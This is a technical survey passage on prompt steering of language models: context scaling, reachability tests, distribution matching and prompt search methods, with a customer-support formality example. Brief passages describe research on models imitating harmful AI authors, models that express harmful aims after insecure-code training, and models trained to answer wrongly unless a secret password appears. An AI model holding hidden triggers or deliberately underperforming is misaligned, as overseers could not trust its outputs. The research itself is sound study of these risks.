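With enough access to the model, a steerer can also scale the evidence from text that is already in the context. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, calculate the next-token probabilities twice, once with a chosen piece of context and once without it, and combine them:

log p_new(v) = (1 + λ) log p(v | with) − λ log p(v | without) + constant.

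The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary output, and setting it to −1 removes the effect of the piece. We can rewrite the right-hand side as

log p(v | without) + (1 + λ) [log p(v | with) − log p(v | without)] + constant.

For any two tokens, the constant cancels, so the new log-odds are the log-odds without the piece plus 1 + λ times the shift that the piece causes. Suppose a formal instruction raises the probability of "Dear" from 20% to 30%, with "Hi" as the only alternative. That is a shift of 0.54 nats. With λ = 1 the shift doubles and "Dear" gets 42%, and with λ = 3 it quadruples and "Dear" gets 68%. (The paper also gives a formula for whole texts in which the exponent is λ instead of 1 + λ. This doesn't match its definition, and because the method rescales the probabilities at every token, a formula for the whole text would only be approximate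 anyway.)

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals the amount by which seeing token v would raise the log-probability that the piece was in the context. Raising λ therefore has the side effect of favouring words from which a reader could guess the context. He and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to explain Newton's second law to someone who had written "I am a toddler". As λ increased, giggling and exclamation marks replaced the physics.

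In the main experiment, the model described films to people who had stated a preference for a genre, usually one that didn't suit the film. Fifteen participants rated 70 descriptions for personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which λ had produced them. Ratings tended to rise with λ over the range from −1 to 3 (rank correlation 0.67). But a more personalised description wasn't necessarily accurate. The most strongly steered description of *Blade Runner 2049* for a comedy fan dwelt on the film's supposed humour. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3. The method usually ran into numerical problems from about λ = 4. Negative values didn't reliably produce the opposite of the context. For example, turning down "I am of low STEM proficiency" had a weaker effect than turning up its opposite.

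The same calculation can also be used to infer which context best explains a text. He and colleagues took hateful tweets that only implied their message, treated several possible messages as contexts, and chose the one that made the tweet most probable. For two of the three target groups, this was more accurate than asking a language model directly, and for the third it was slightly less accurate.

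Context Steering needs the next-token log-probabilities for both contexts, and the steerer has to choose each token from the combined distribution and feed it back to the model. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation. He and colleagues suggest it could also work with hosted models that return log-probabilities. But as described earlier, several current services don't provide them or don't accept a partly written reply, so in practice the method suits models with published weights. He and colleagues also expect the effect to weaken when the input is long.

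### What the context is evidence of

The examples so far compare two hypotheses that the steerer has chosen, but a context can also support hypotheses the steerer never considered. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model's training data to a camera's recordings. The camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into a training set. On this view, a prompt is an observation that certain words appeared in the recordings, and the model's continuation depends on which circumstances would best explain those words.

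A developer who prompts a model with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" could get any kind of document that might have that title, including one that offers no solution. When Hubinger and colleagues gave this title to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report", after an alignment research organisation, in front of the title, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present one. Each result was a single sample, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that a document that claims to solve the problem needn't be the model's best attempt at solving it.

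Suppose, using invented numbers, that one document in a million is a genuine breakthrough and one in ten thousand is a parody. If every breakthrough and a tenth of parodies have a title like this, a document with such a title is ten times as likely to be a parody as a breakthrough. If the developer adds a detail that is 50 times as common in real reports as in parodies, the odds become five to one in favour of a real report. Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding more observations, such as the date and web address of a reliable source, to rule out fiction and jokes. A good detail is likely to appear in the intended source and unlikely to appear in the alternatives. Extra praise for the solution might barely change the odds, or even make a parody more likely.

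A very unusual context may look like fiction, but it may also look like a prompt for a language model, in which case the most likely continuation is more of the prompt. Or it may look like earlier output from the model itself or from another AI system. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, whose players were probably two outstanding humans in 1990 but almost certainly computers by 2022. Similarly, asking for superhuman work makes an AI a more plausible author. This is their main safety concern, because the model might then imitate an AI with harmful aims.

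The support company could run into a more mundane version of this problem with an instruction such as "You are the most exquisitely formal butler in England". The instruction is evidence that formal language will follow, but perhaps also comedy. The company might get a high J and also complaints from customers who think the assistant is mocking them.

### Models trained on instructions and rewards

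Hubinger and colleagues start from a model that only predicts text, but most people use models with further training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on such training, compares Llama 3.1 405B with Tülu 3 405B, a version of it that was trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush and continues with what looks like a scraped web page, while Tülu 3 gives a short answer. The objection is that Tülu 3 has learned to produce answers that people like and no longer estimates where the words came from.

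Further training could still fit the account if it only changed the prior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers raise the probability of replies that earn a high reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution. If r(y) is the reward for reply y and β is the weight of a standard version of the penalty, the best possible result is

p_new(y | c) ∝ p_old(y | c) exp(r(y)/β).

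If training reaches the optimum, the log-odds between two replies shift by the difference in their rewards divided by β, so the reward acts like a fixed amount of evidence.

Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the broader idea that the trained model is still a predictor, with a condition built in. They consider it plausible but uncertain, because training might keep only the machinery the model used to predict a helpful agent's choices, and the model might then use it to pursue rewards directly. A simple goal might also be easier for the network to represent than a complicated condition.

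Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models remain largely predictors after further training, which refines one of the characters they learned to simulate, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but it is evidence of malice only if nobody requested it. The difference is hard to explain if training only teaches a model to repeat certain replies. These experiments concern what models learn in training, so they support the evidence account of prompts only indirectly. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona selection model explains. The results of Bigelow and colleagues are more direct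 evidence, because all the models in their main tests had instruction training.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how models update their beliefs when shown the results of biased coin flips. The models often started with a poor prior but updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. If the same holds for tone, casual sample replies in a prompt could override an instruction to be formal.

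*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' actual updates with the updates implied by their own likelihoods. Across five model families, the correlation between the two was higher for larger and more capable models. But correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are large enough. If every update were half as large as it should be, the correlation would still be perfect, and the company would need twice as many examples as it expected. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends this test to beliefs that researchers read from a model's activations, which may differ from the beliefs the model states.

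*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) summarises the clearest evidence against the account, which comes from Falck and colleagues (2024). They tested the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian learner can't expect its forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose a learner thinks the next reply has a 30% chance of being formal, and seeing a formal reply would raise its forecast for the one after to 50%. Seeing a casual reply must then lower that forecast to about 21%, so that the average stays at 30%. Language models broke this rule on several synthetic tasks, and Falck and colleagues concluded that the models aren't Bayesian in general. When a model breaks the rule, its own generated text can push its later predictions in a consistent direction, even though that text contains no new information about the world. The log-odds sum may still give the right direction for an edit, but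 it's less reliable in a long conversation where much of the context is the model's own output.

Reward training can also change how a model balances its prior against new evidence. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with small GPT models trained from scratch on 9 million games played by a Bayesian player, so the ideal response to every piece of evidence was known exactly. Reward training made some models give too little weight to new evidence, depending on how often the model had already succeeded with the right action and how much experience the training provided. When the right action was rare, each training run either learned it or failed completely. The formula with r(y)/β doesn't capture this because it describes the optimum, which training may not reach, since it can't reward a reply that the model never produces.

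## Testing whether the desired behaviour can be reached

Even if the company can predict which way an edit will push J, there may be no prompt that takes J to 80%. It would be better to learn this before running a search. A model can be easy to steer towards one kind of target and hard to steer towards another. The target might be an exact output, such as opening every reply with "Dear Customer"; a measured property, such as replies that score about 0.8 on a formality scale; or a distribution, such as four in five replies being formal and the rest casual.

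### What counts as reaching a target

Under greedy decoding, a model produces a single output for each context. The reachable set from a starting context, such as a customer's message, contains every output the model produces after some allowed edit, such as adding a system prompt of up to 200 tokens. The controllable set contains the outputs that are reachable from every starting context or, in a looser version, from nearly every one.

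When replies are sampled, the definition needs a threshold. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any reply can follow any context if someone samples for long enough. Soatto and colleagues therefore count only sentences with a probability of at least θ, and call a model controllable if a user can bring the probability of any meaningful sentence close to 1. This standard is hard to meet for long replies, because a 100-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 99% appears only 37% of the time.

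For a measured property, the reachable set contains scores instead of texts. A target score is easier to reach than a specific text because many different replies have the same score. The target still needs a tolerance, because under greedy decoding a finite set of prompts gives a finite set of scores, which may not include a target of, for example, exactly 0.8.

When the target is a distribution, the reachable set is the set of output distributions that the edits can produce. We can count a target as reached if some edit brings the total variation distance to it below a chosen threshold. The company cares only about the share of formal replies, so it can use J instead of the whole distribution and ask which values of J its prompts can attain. A sample containing both formal and casual replies shows that both are possible, but not that any prompt produces them in a ratio of four to one.

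Controllability also allows a different edit for each starting context. For example, one instruction might produce formal replies only to customers who write formally, and another only to customers who write casually. A formal reply is then reachable from every message, but no single system prompt produces one for all of them. The company would need software that chooses the instruction based on each message.

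### Forcing a single next word

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied the simplest exact output, a single next token under greedy decoding. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and chose a target token for each. They then used automated searches with access to the models' weights to look for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token.

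They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passages and targets if prefixes of at most k tokens fail to reach the target in no more than a fraction ε of cases. For example, if prefixes of up to ten tokens reach 97% of the targets, the model meets this definition with k = 10 and ε = 0.03. The table shows the share of targets they reached with prefixes of up to ten tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
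|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model found likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

Some of the true next tokens were probably the models' first choice already, so the top row partly measures how well the models predict Wikipedia. The uniformly drawn tokens are more informative, because most of them would make no sense as a continuation. Falcon-7b still produced nearly half of them, and in some cases a prefix of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. A target's initial rank did little to predict how long a prefix it needed, so a low initial probability is poor evidence that a token cannot be reached.

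A failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable, because the search may have missed a prefix that works. The percentages are therefore lower limits on the share of targets that ten tokens can reach. The share of failures fell roughly exponentially as the prefix grew, so longer prefixes might well have reached more targets. The second row has 1,875 cases for each of the smaller models, but they came from only 25 passages, so its results are less certain than the number of cases would imply.

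These results are consistent with the continuity theorem, under which a few tokens make little difference in a long context, because the passages were so short that a ten-token prefix made up between 24% and 56% of the context. The results don't show that ten tokens would have as much effect in front of a 10,000-token conversation.

The experiment also doesn't answer the company's real question, because changing which token is most likely achieves much less than setting the probabilities of all tokens. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post about the paper, lists precise control of the next-token distribution as an unsolved problem.

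### When the starting text outweighs the prompt

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a prompt can do to a single self-attention layer. They asked whether k prompt tokens can make the layer produce a target set of vectors, one for each position in the starting text, rather than a target word. At each position, adding prompt tokens shrinks the starting text's contribution to attention's weighted average but can't change its direction. If that contribution points partly away from the target, the prompt has to cancel the misaligned part.

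Let b be the length of the misaligned part when there is no prompt. Let a be the total attention weight on the starting text, before attention scales the weights to add up to 1. Let w be the largest weight a prompt token can receive, and v the length of the longest vector it can contribute. If the prompt tokens receive a total weight of A, the misaligned part shrinks to ab/(a + A), while the prompt's own contribution is at most Av/(a + A). The prompt can cancel the misaligned part only if Av is at least ab. Since A can't exceed kw, the target is unreachable if

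b > k × (wv/a).

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the right-hand side, while doubling the length of the starting text roughly doubles a and so roughly halves the right-hand side. So the prompt's length matters relative to that of the starting text, much as in the continuity theorem.

The theorem can only show that a target is unreachable. If b is below the limit, the target may or may not be reachable. The weight w is the exponential of the largest possible attention score, and w can be so large that the condition rules out nothing. Real models also have many layers with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues regard the problem as open for such models. The theorem explains why a long conversation can outweigh a short prompt, but the company can't use it to work out how long its prompt should be.

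### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a project from Apple, needs only text access to the model to estimate what is reachable. A dialogue begins with a starting context. At each turn, the user adds an input, the model replies, and a scoring function turns the reply into a number, which the user's next input can depend on. The reachable set at turn t contains the scores that replies at that turn can have.

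To estimate which scores can be reached, the steerer chooses a distribution of inputs, samples from it, runs the dialogues and records their scores. The steerer then divides the range of scores, from 0 to 1, into N bands, for instance ten bands of width 0.1, and ignores any band that receives less than a share p of the dialogues, because no sample of practical size can find arbitrarily rare outcomes.

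The number of samples follows from a short argument. A band with a probability of at least p escapes all m samples with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. With N bands, the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the steerer needs

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p).

For ten bands, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 104 dialogues. Because it applies to any model, this can be more than a particular model needs. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on Google's Gemma3-4B with one starting context, 104 samples met the guarantee, but about 40 would have been enough.

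To estimate the controllable set, the steerer repeats this from k randomly chosen starting contexts and keeps the bands that turn up in all of them. Cheng and colleagues accept a band as controllable if it is reachable from a share of at least 1 − α of starting contexts. With α = 0.1, a band that falls short of this survives k contexts with a probability of less than 0.9^k. Their second formula is

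k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α),

where ε limits the error from wrongly included bands and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With ε and δ_C both at 0.05, k is 57.

To have 95% confidence in all 57 estimates at once, the steerer needs to run 182 dialogues from each context, or roughly 10,400 in total. This number keeps the probability of a miss in each context to about 0.0009. With only 104 dialogues per context, the guarantee for each context would hold with 95% confidence, but all 57 would hold together with a confidence of only 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. The estimates have to hold together because missing a band in a single context is enough to remove that band from the final set. The joint confidence is 0.95 for the choice of contexts times 0.95 for the estimates, or about 90%.

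At two cents a reply, as in the earlier example, 10,400 single-turn dialogues would cost the company about $210, and five-turn dialogues about five times as much. Raising the joint confidence to 95%, the level Cheng and colleagues used, takes about 12,400 dialogues if the steerer divides the allowed error well. Finding rarer outcomes takes far more dialogues. Lowering p from 5% to 1% raises the number from 10,400 to about 53,000.

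When α is above 0, the estimated set can leave out a band that belongs in it, although Cheng and colleagues write that it can't. A band reachable from 95% of starting contexts belongs in the set, yet it has only about a 5% chance of being reachable from all 57 sampled contexts. The opposite error can occur just below the cut-off, where a band with a probability of 4% doesn't count as reachable but 182 samples will almost always hit it. The company would learn more from the number of contexts in which each band appeared than from the list of bands that appeared in all of them.

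### Asking small models for a given formality

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a task close to the company's. They asked a model for a story with a formality between 0% and 100%, chosen at random, and scored the reply with a neural network trained to rate formality. If the score was off, they told the model in the next message whether it had been too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual figures. The dialogue could run for up to five turns. Another language model wrote the conversation openings used as starting contexts, and decoding was greedy.

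The models were three small ones from 2025, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. With the request alone, none could reach the full range of formality within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. The researchers then added five worked examples to the request, from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% to an invitation addressed to "Kind sir" at 100%. With these, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. The five examples without feedback helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback without examples, while SmolLM3-3B benefited more from the feedback.

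The feedback didn't make the models settle on the target. They often overshot, even though the message gave them the size of the error. Qwen3-4B tended to copy the example nearest to the requested score and change a few words. Asked for 25.65%, it complained about the weather at 12.27% and then, after one correction, at 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it gave replies that scored between 99.6% and 99.7% four times after its first attempt at 99.72%, and the last of them repeated an earlier reply word for word. (A miss of three points is within the tolerance of 0.1 that the researchers used for the reachable set, so the band still counts as reached.)

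Larger models did better. In Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without worked examples, the controllable share of the formality range grew with model size up to the largest. Accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 14-billion model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. The paper is inconsistent about whether these dialogues had one turn or five, so the figures are hard to compare with the others. They also don't show how current commercial models would perform.

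Results on one task were a poor guide to results on another. With worked examples, Gemma3-4B reached 61% of the requested range of average word lengths and Qwen3-4B only 7%. When asked for an odd or an even number, Qwen was fully controllable but Gemma wasn't. Sampling replies instead of decoding greedily made them less faithful to the request, but the overall pattern was similar.

A model could cover every band without obeying the request if it ignored the requested number and varied its tone for unrelated reasons. Something similar happened when Cheng and colleagues asked image generators for pictures with a given colour saturation. Two of the generators produced the full range, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The researchers therefore also report correlations and average errors, and the company should do the same.

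### Some string or a sensible request

Bhargava and colleagues found that a few tokens could force almost any plausible next word, while Cheng and colleagues found that small models often couldn't produce a simple property on request. The results are compatible because Bhargava and colleagues counted a target as reachable if they could find one string that worked, and their search didn't favour strings that a person might write. Cheng and colleagues drew inputs from a narrow distribution, in which every request for formality used the same wording with a different number. Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens. If only one of these worked, it would almost certainly not appear in 182 draws.

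So "unreachable" in a sampling test means that the chosen inputs rarely or never produce the desired behaviour. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, starting contexts or scoring functions, and they checked that the requested levels of formality were reachable with some input. If their test had found that a model can't write casually when asked for "10% formal", a prompt with twenty casual sample replies might still have worked.

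Soatto and colleagues also restrict the inputs, in their case to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as text found on the internet and anything that can be assembled from pieces of it. The sentences needn't be true or sensible. They exclude gibberish because it is far from the model's training data, which makes the reachable set unpredictable. Their targets are meanings instead of exact sentences, and they define a meaning as a group of sentences that are equivalent in the model's own representation.

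They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within this space, but the argument relies on strong assumptions. They assume that every meaning has, in effect, exactly one meaning that leads to it. They also prove that control over the last few tokens of a conversation is guaranteed if, with all other tokens fixed, each choice of one particular earlier token leads to a different next token. Real models clearly violate this condition for tokens. When Pasten and colleagues changed one symbol in a long string of zeros, the models still predicted a zero. The proof doesn't show whether the condition holds for meanings, which is an empirical question.

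Bhargava and colleagues object that leaving out meaningless text makes the results hard to apply, because real systems receive it. That's a good objection if the concern is an attacker, who can type anything. The company, however, wouldn't put a string of random tokens in its system prompt, where it might have untested side effects. The right inputs for the company to consider are the prompts it would be willing to use, a set much smaller than all strings but much more varied than one template.

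### Getting four formal replies in five

A target of 80% formal replies is harder to test than a single formal reply, because one reply is very little evidence about J. The company can adapt the sampling argument by treating each prompt as one draw and J as its score. Suppose at least 5% of the prompts it would be willing to use bring J close to 80%. If it draws 59 of them at random, the chance that none does is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With 400 replies per prompt, spread over different customers' messages, the estimate of J has a standard error of 0.02 when J is near 80%. The test takes 23,600 replies and costs about $470. If none of the 59 prompts comes close, suitable prompts are probably rare, though a directed search might still find one.

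An overall rate of 80% can also hide differences between customers. Two thirds of them might receive formal replies 95% of the time and the other third only 50% of the time. If the company wants 80% for every kind of customer, it has to estimate the rate separately for each.

Intermediate rates may be particularly hard to reach. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied how well models match a distribution, and how ordinary instruction training affects this. They distinguish examples in the context that remind a model how to do something it already knows, such as classifying a review as positive, from examples that contain new information that should change the model's probabilities, such as one person's answers to a survey. They call a model's ability to use the second kind in-context steerability.

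To measure it, they assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' opinions, poems of a particular form and numbers drawn from random distributions. They gave a model a description of each task and some examples, then recorded the probability it assigned to the next real output. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over different numbers of examples. For multiple-choice tasks, they also recorded how often the model's top choice was right.

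Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-trained versions in three families, Gemma-3-12b, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction-trained models were given the best of three prompt formats, but they were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2, so the training hadn't damaged their use of examples in general. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that instruction training may give a model prior expectations too strong for a few examples to shift. In the log-odds formula, that would mean a starting point far from zero.

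Accuracy understates the effect of instruction training. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, instruction training lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10, because it made the model far too confident in its wrong answers. The base model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, and the instruction-trained model gave it less than 2%.

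To test whether models could match whole distributions, Sorensen and colleagues described a population or a random process, asked a question, and compared the model's probabilities for the valid answers with the true distribution. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is 0 when they match. It averaged 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-trained ones. Instruction training made the match worse in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama, which got better at predicting draws from an urn, although the researchers write that the match got worse on every task.

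The base models' good scores cover only their valid answers, which received only about half of the models' probability. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of these answers to add up to 1 before comparing them. A company using one of these models would get roughly the right mixture among the usable replies, but also many unusable ones.

The paper's method, Spectrum Tuning, is further training meant to fix both problems. Each training text consists of a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, and the model learns only from its predictions of the outputs. Since it must predict the first output from the description alone, it does best by spreading its probability over the possible outputs in the right proportions. It can then improve its predictions of later outputs by updating on the earlier ones.

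On sources outside the training data, the average divergence fell to 0.069, and more than 90% of the probability went to valid answers. Spectrum Tuning matched the true distribution better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in 1. On steerability, it mostly recovered what the base models could already do. Its loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but accuracy improved in only 3 and fell in 2. Most results on free text were ties.

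The new models were generally worse than the instruction-trained ones at standard tests with a single right answer, and they often failed to follow precise requests such as answering in five words. The company also couldn't apply the method to a hosted model, because the method changes the weights. The experiments didn't use the largest commercial models or examine the formality of customer service. But they show that training affects which distributions a prompt can reach, so an instruction such as "make four in five replies formal" may well produce formal replies nearly every time.

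The company can still reach its target without a prompt whose J is 80%, by having software choose at random between a prompt with a rate above the target and one with a rate below it. If a new prompt gives 95% formal replies and the current one gives 20%, using the new prompt in 80% of conversations brings the overall rate to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%, or 80%. This works if the company wants a certain mixture across all its conversations, but not if it wants a mixture within each one, because most customers would get an assistant that is almost always formal and the rest would get one that is mostly casual.

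## Searching for a context when every candidate can be scored

Once the company has a rule for deciding whether a reply is formal, it can estimate J for any prompt, and finding a good prompt becomes a search problem. It can't test every candidate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ (about 10⁴⁷) strings of only ten tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are far too many to test at two cents a reply.

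The company can shrink the space by deciding what to vary. If it keeps its instructions fixed and picks five sample replies from a file of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets, or 9 billion counting different orders separately. It can also vary the wording of the instructions, but then a person or a language model has to write the candidates. Or it can replace the words with a vector prompt.

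### Following a gradient

If the steerer has the model's weights, gradients can help to choose replacement tokens. The search needs a differentiable score f, such as the logit of "Dear" minus the logit of "Hi". One backward pass through the network gives the gradient gᵢ of f at every position i in the prompt. Swapping the token there, with embedding e, for one with embedding e′ changes f by about

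gᵢ · (e′ − e).

With this formula, the steerer can estimate the effect of all 500,000 single-token swaps in a ten-token prompt without running the model on any of them. Because a slope only roughly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another, the program then runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the best one, and computes the gradients again. This method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

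GCG tends to produce strings that no person would write. A later method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), therefore adds a reward for natural text. It looks for the tokens t₁ to tₙ that maximise

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token tᵢ after the tokens before it. EPO keeps the best prompt for each of several values of λ, so the steerer can choose between a strong effect and a fluent text. (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, print the second term with the opposite sign, which would reward unlikely text.)

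In vector prompt tuning, the steerer puts vectors (say, 32) in front of the text, runs the model on labelled examples, and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent to make the right answers more likely. An embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 32 vectors has 131,072 numbers to adjust.

### How much a vector prompt can hold

In the position paper *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (March 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that providers should let customers send vectors as well as text. To support this, they trained prompts for Llama 3 8B Instruct on SST-5, a task of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They tuned the vector prompts by gradient and the text prompts with TextGrad, in which a language model criticizes a prompt and then revises it. With more labelled examples, the text prompts improved at first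 but soon levelled off, while the vector prompts kept improving over the whole range tested.

Yang and colleagues attribute this result to a limit of text itself. But the experiment covered only one task, one model and one text optimiser, so better prompts may exist that TextGrad didn't find. The task also suits gradient training well, because it has five fixed labels and plenty of examples. The result is good evidence that vectors can capture more from labelled data than TextGrad did, but weaker evidence about text prompts in general.

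The improvement has a limit. Meyer and colleagues studied how many arbitrary pairs of inputs and outputs a prompt can make a transformer reproduce. If each pair takes m tokens, the number that a prompt of length L can reliably convey grows no faster than L/m. Writing the pairs out as text also takes space in proportion to their number. Vectors may need less space per pair, but the total still grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs. They also proved that for every transformer, however long the prompt, the share of possible answers that any prompt can produce falls exponentially once the number of pairs passes a certain point.

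These limits apply to arbitrary pairs, which the model has to memorise one by one. Sorting reviews by sentiment takes a general rule, which may need much less space, so the theorems don't predict where the curve for SST-5 would flatten.

### Searching with scores alone

Without gradients, a search over 131,072 numbers needs a great many evaluations. Black-Box Tuning (2022) reduces the number of unknowns. For a prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in all, it can use a fixed random matrix to generate every value from 500 numbers, and search over only those 500. The search uses an evolution strategy, which repeatedly draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, scores them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement.

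Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, also tuned vector prompts without gradients, and learned a distribution over prompts instead of a single one. They found their methods competitive with gradient-based tuning and sometimes better, but Yang and colleagues write that gradient-free methods generally do worse. The support company couldn't use vector prompts through an ordinary text interface, because the provider has to accept vectors as input.

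InstructZero (2023) works around this with a second, open model, which takes the vector as input and writes an instruction in ordinary words. The hosted model receives only that instruction, and the score of its replies goes back to the search. Many vectors lead to the same instruction, so *PRESTO* applies one score to all of them.

InstructZero chooses its next vector by Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score μ of each untested vector and estimates the uncertainty σ of that prediction. A common rule is to test the candidate with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how much the search values uncertainty. With κ = 2, a candidate with μ = 0.70 and σ = 0.02 gets 0.74, while one with μ = 0.66 and σ = 0.06 gets 0.78. The search tests the second, despite its lower predicted score, because its true score could be much higher than predicted. INSTINCT,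 another method from 2023, makes the predictions with a neural network, an approach called a neural bandit. MIPROv2, a common baseline for newer methods, applies Bayesian search to combinations of instructions and worked examples.

### Letting a language model propose the rewrites

A language model can also propose candidates directly, which keeps the search among prompts that make sense. In the simplest version, the steerer shows a model some examples of the task, asks it to write several sets of instructions, scores each set and keeps the best. OPRO (2023) also shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one, but the model can't work out from a score alone what a prompt got wrong.

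*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives the model a written diagnosis. The method starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model reads the full record of these runs, including the reasoning, tool calls, scores and comments such as a compiler's error messages. It then rewrites the prompt to fix the problems it finds. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

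The choice of which prompt to rewrite matters a lot. GEPA records which prompts have the top score on each validation task and drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest to rewrite, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the top score. Suppose one of the support company's prompts gets formal replies to 70% of messages but always fails with customers who write in slang. Another gets 60% but is the only one that works with slang. A search that always rewrites the prompt with the best overall score would abandon the second prompt, whereas GEPA keeps it for later rounds. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the four best.

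### Effect against fluency

ContextBench compares gradient methods with rewriting by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one set of tasks, Graham and colleagues chose 205 features inside open models. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to correspond to a concept, such as emojis or the names of celebrities. For each feature, each method had to write a text that activated it as strongly as possible. The researchers counted only texts that were about as predictable as human writing. Predictability agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency.

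EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o in 97% of cases. GCG did so in 82%, although most of its outputs failed the fluency test. GPT-4o had the feature's description and some examples to work from, but the descriptions were sometimes wrong. One feature responded mainly to the number 1, which its description didn't convey.

The methods ranked differently when they had to rewrite a sentence in a story to make a particular word the likely continuation. GPT-4o, which was given the whole story and the desired word, did best. EPO sometimes found unwanted solutions. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the goal was for economists to find the plan "rash", but EPO filled the sentence with "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which fit the medical sense of the word.

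Graham and colleagues also improved EPO by periodically having a language model make its texts more fluent. Their best variant, which keeps the most effective tokens and has another model fill in the rest, beat plain EPO on 60% of the features.

Gradients helped very little when a partly correct answer scored no better than a wrong one. Some models had been trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a secret password appeared, and the methods had to recover the password. EPO found a one-token password in about 5% of its attempts and never found one of two or three tokens, because part of a password has no effect. Formality is much easier to search for, because half of a good instruction usually helps a little and a language model can infer from the goal what sort of text to write. The company therefore loses little by not having gradients.

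### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO generates several replies to the same question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage scores of Qwen3 8B on tasks held out from both methods. A run is one attempt at a task, including its scoring.

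| Task | Original prompt | GRPO (24,000 runs) | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
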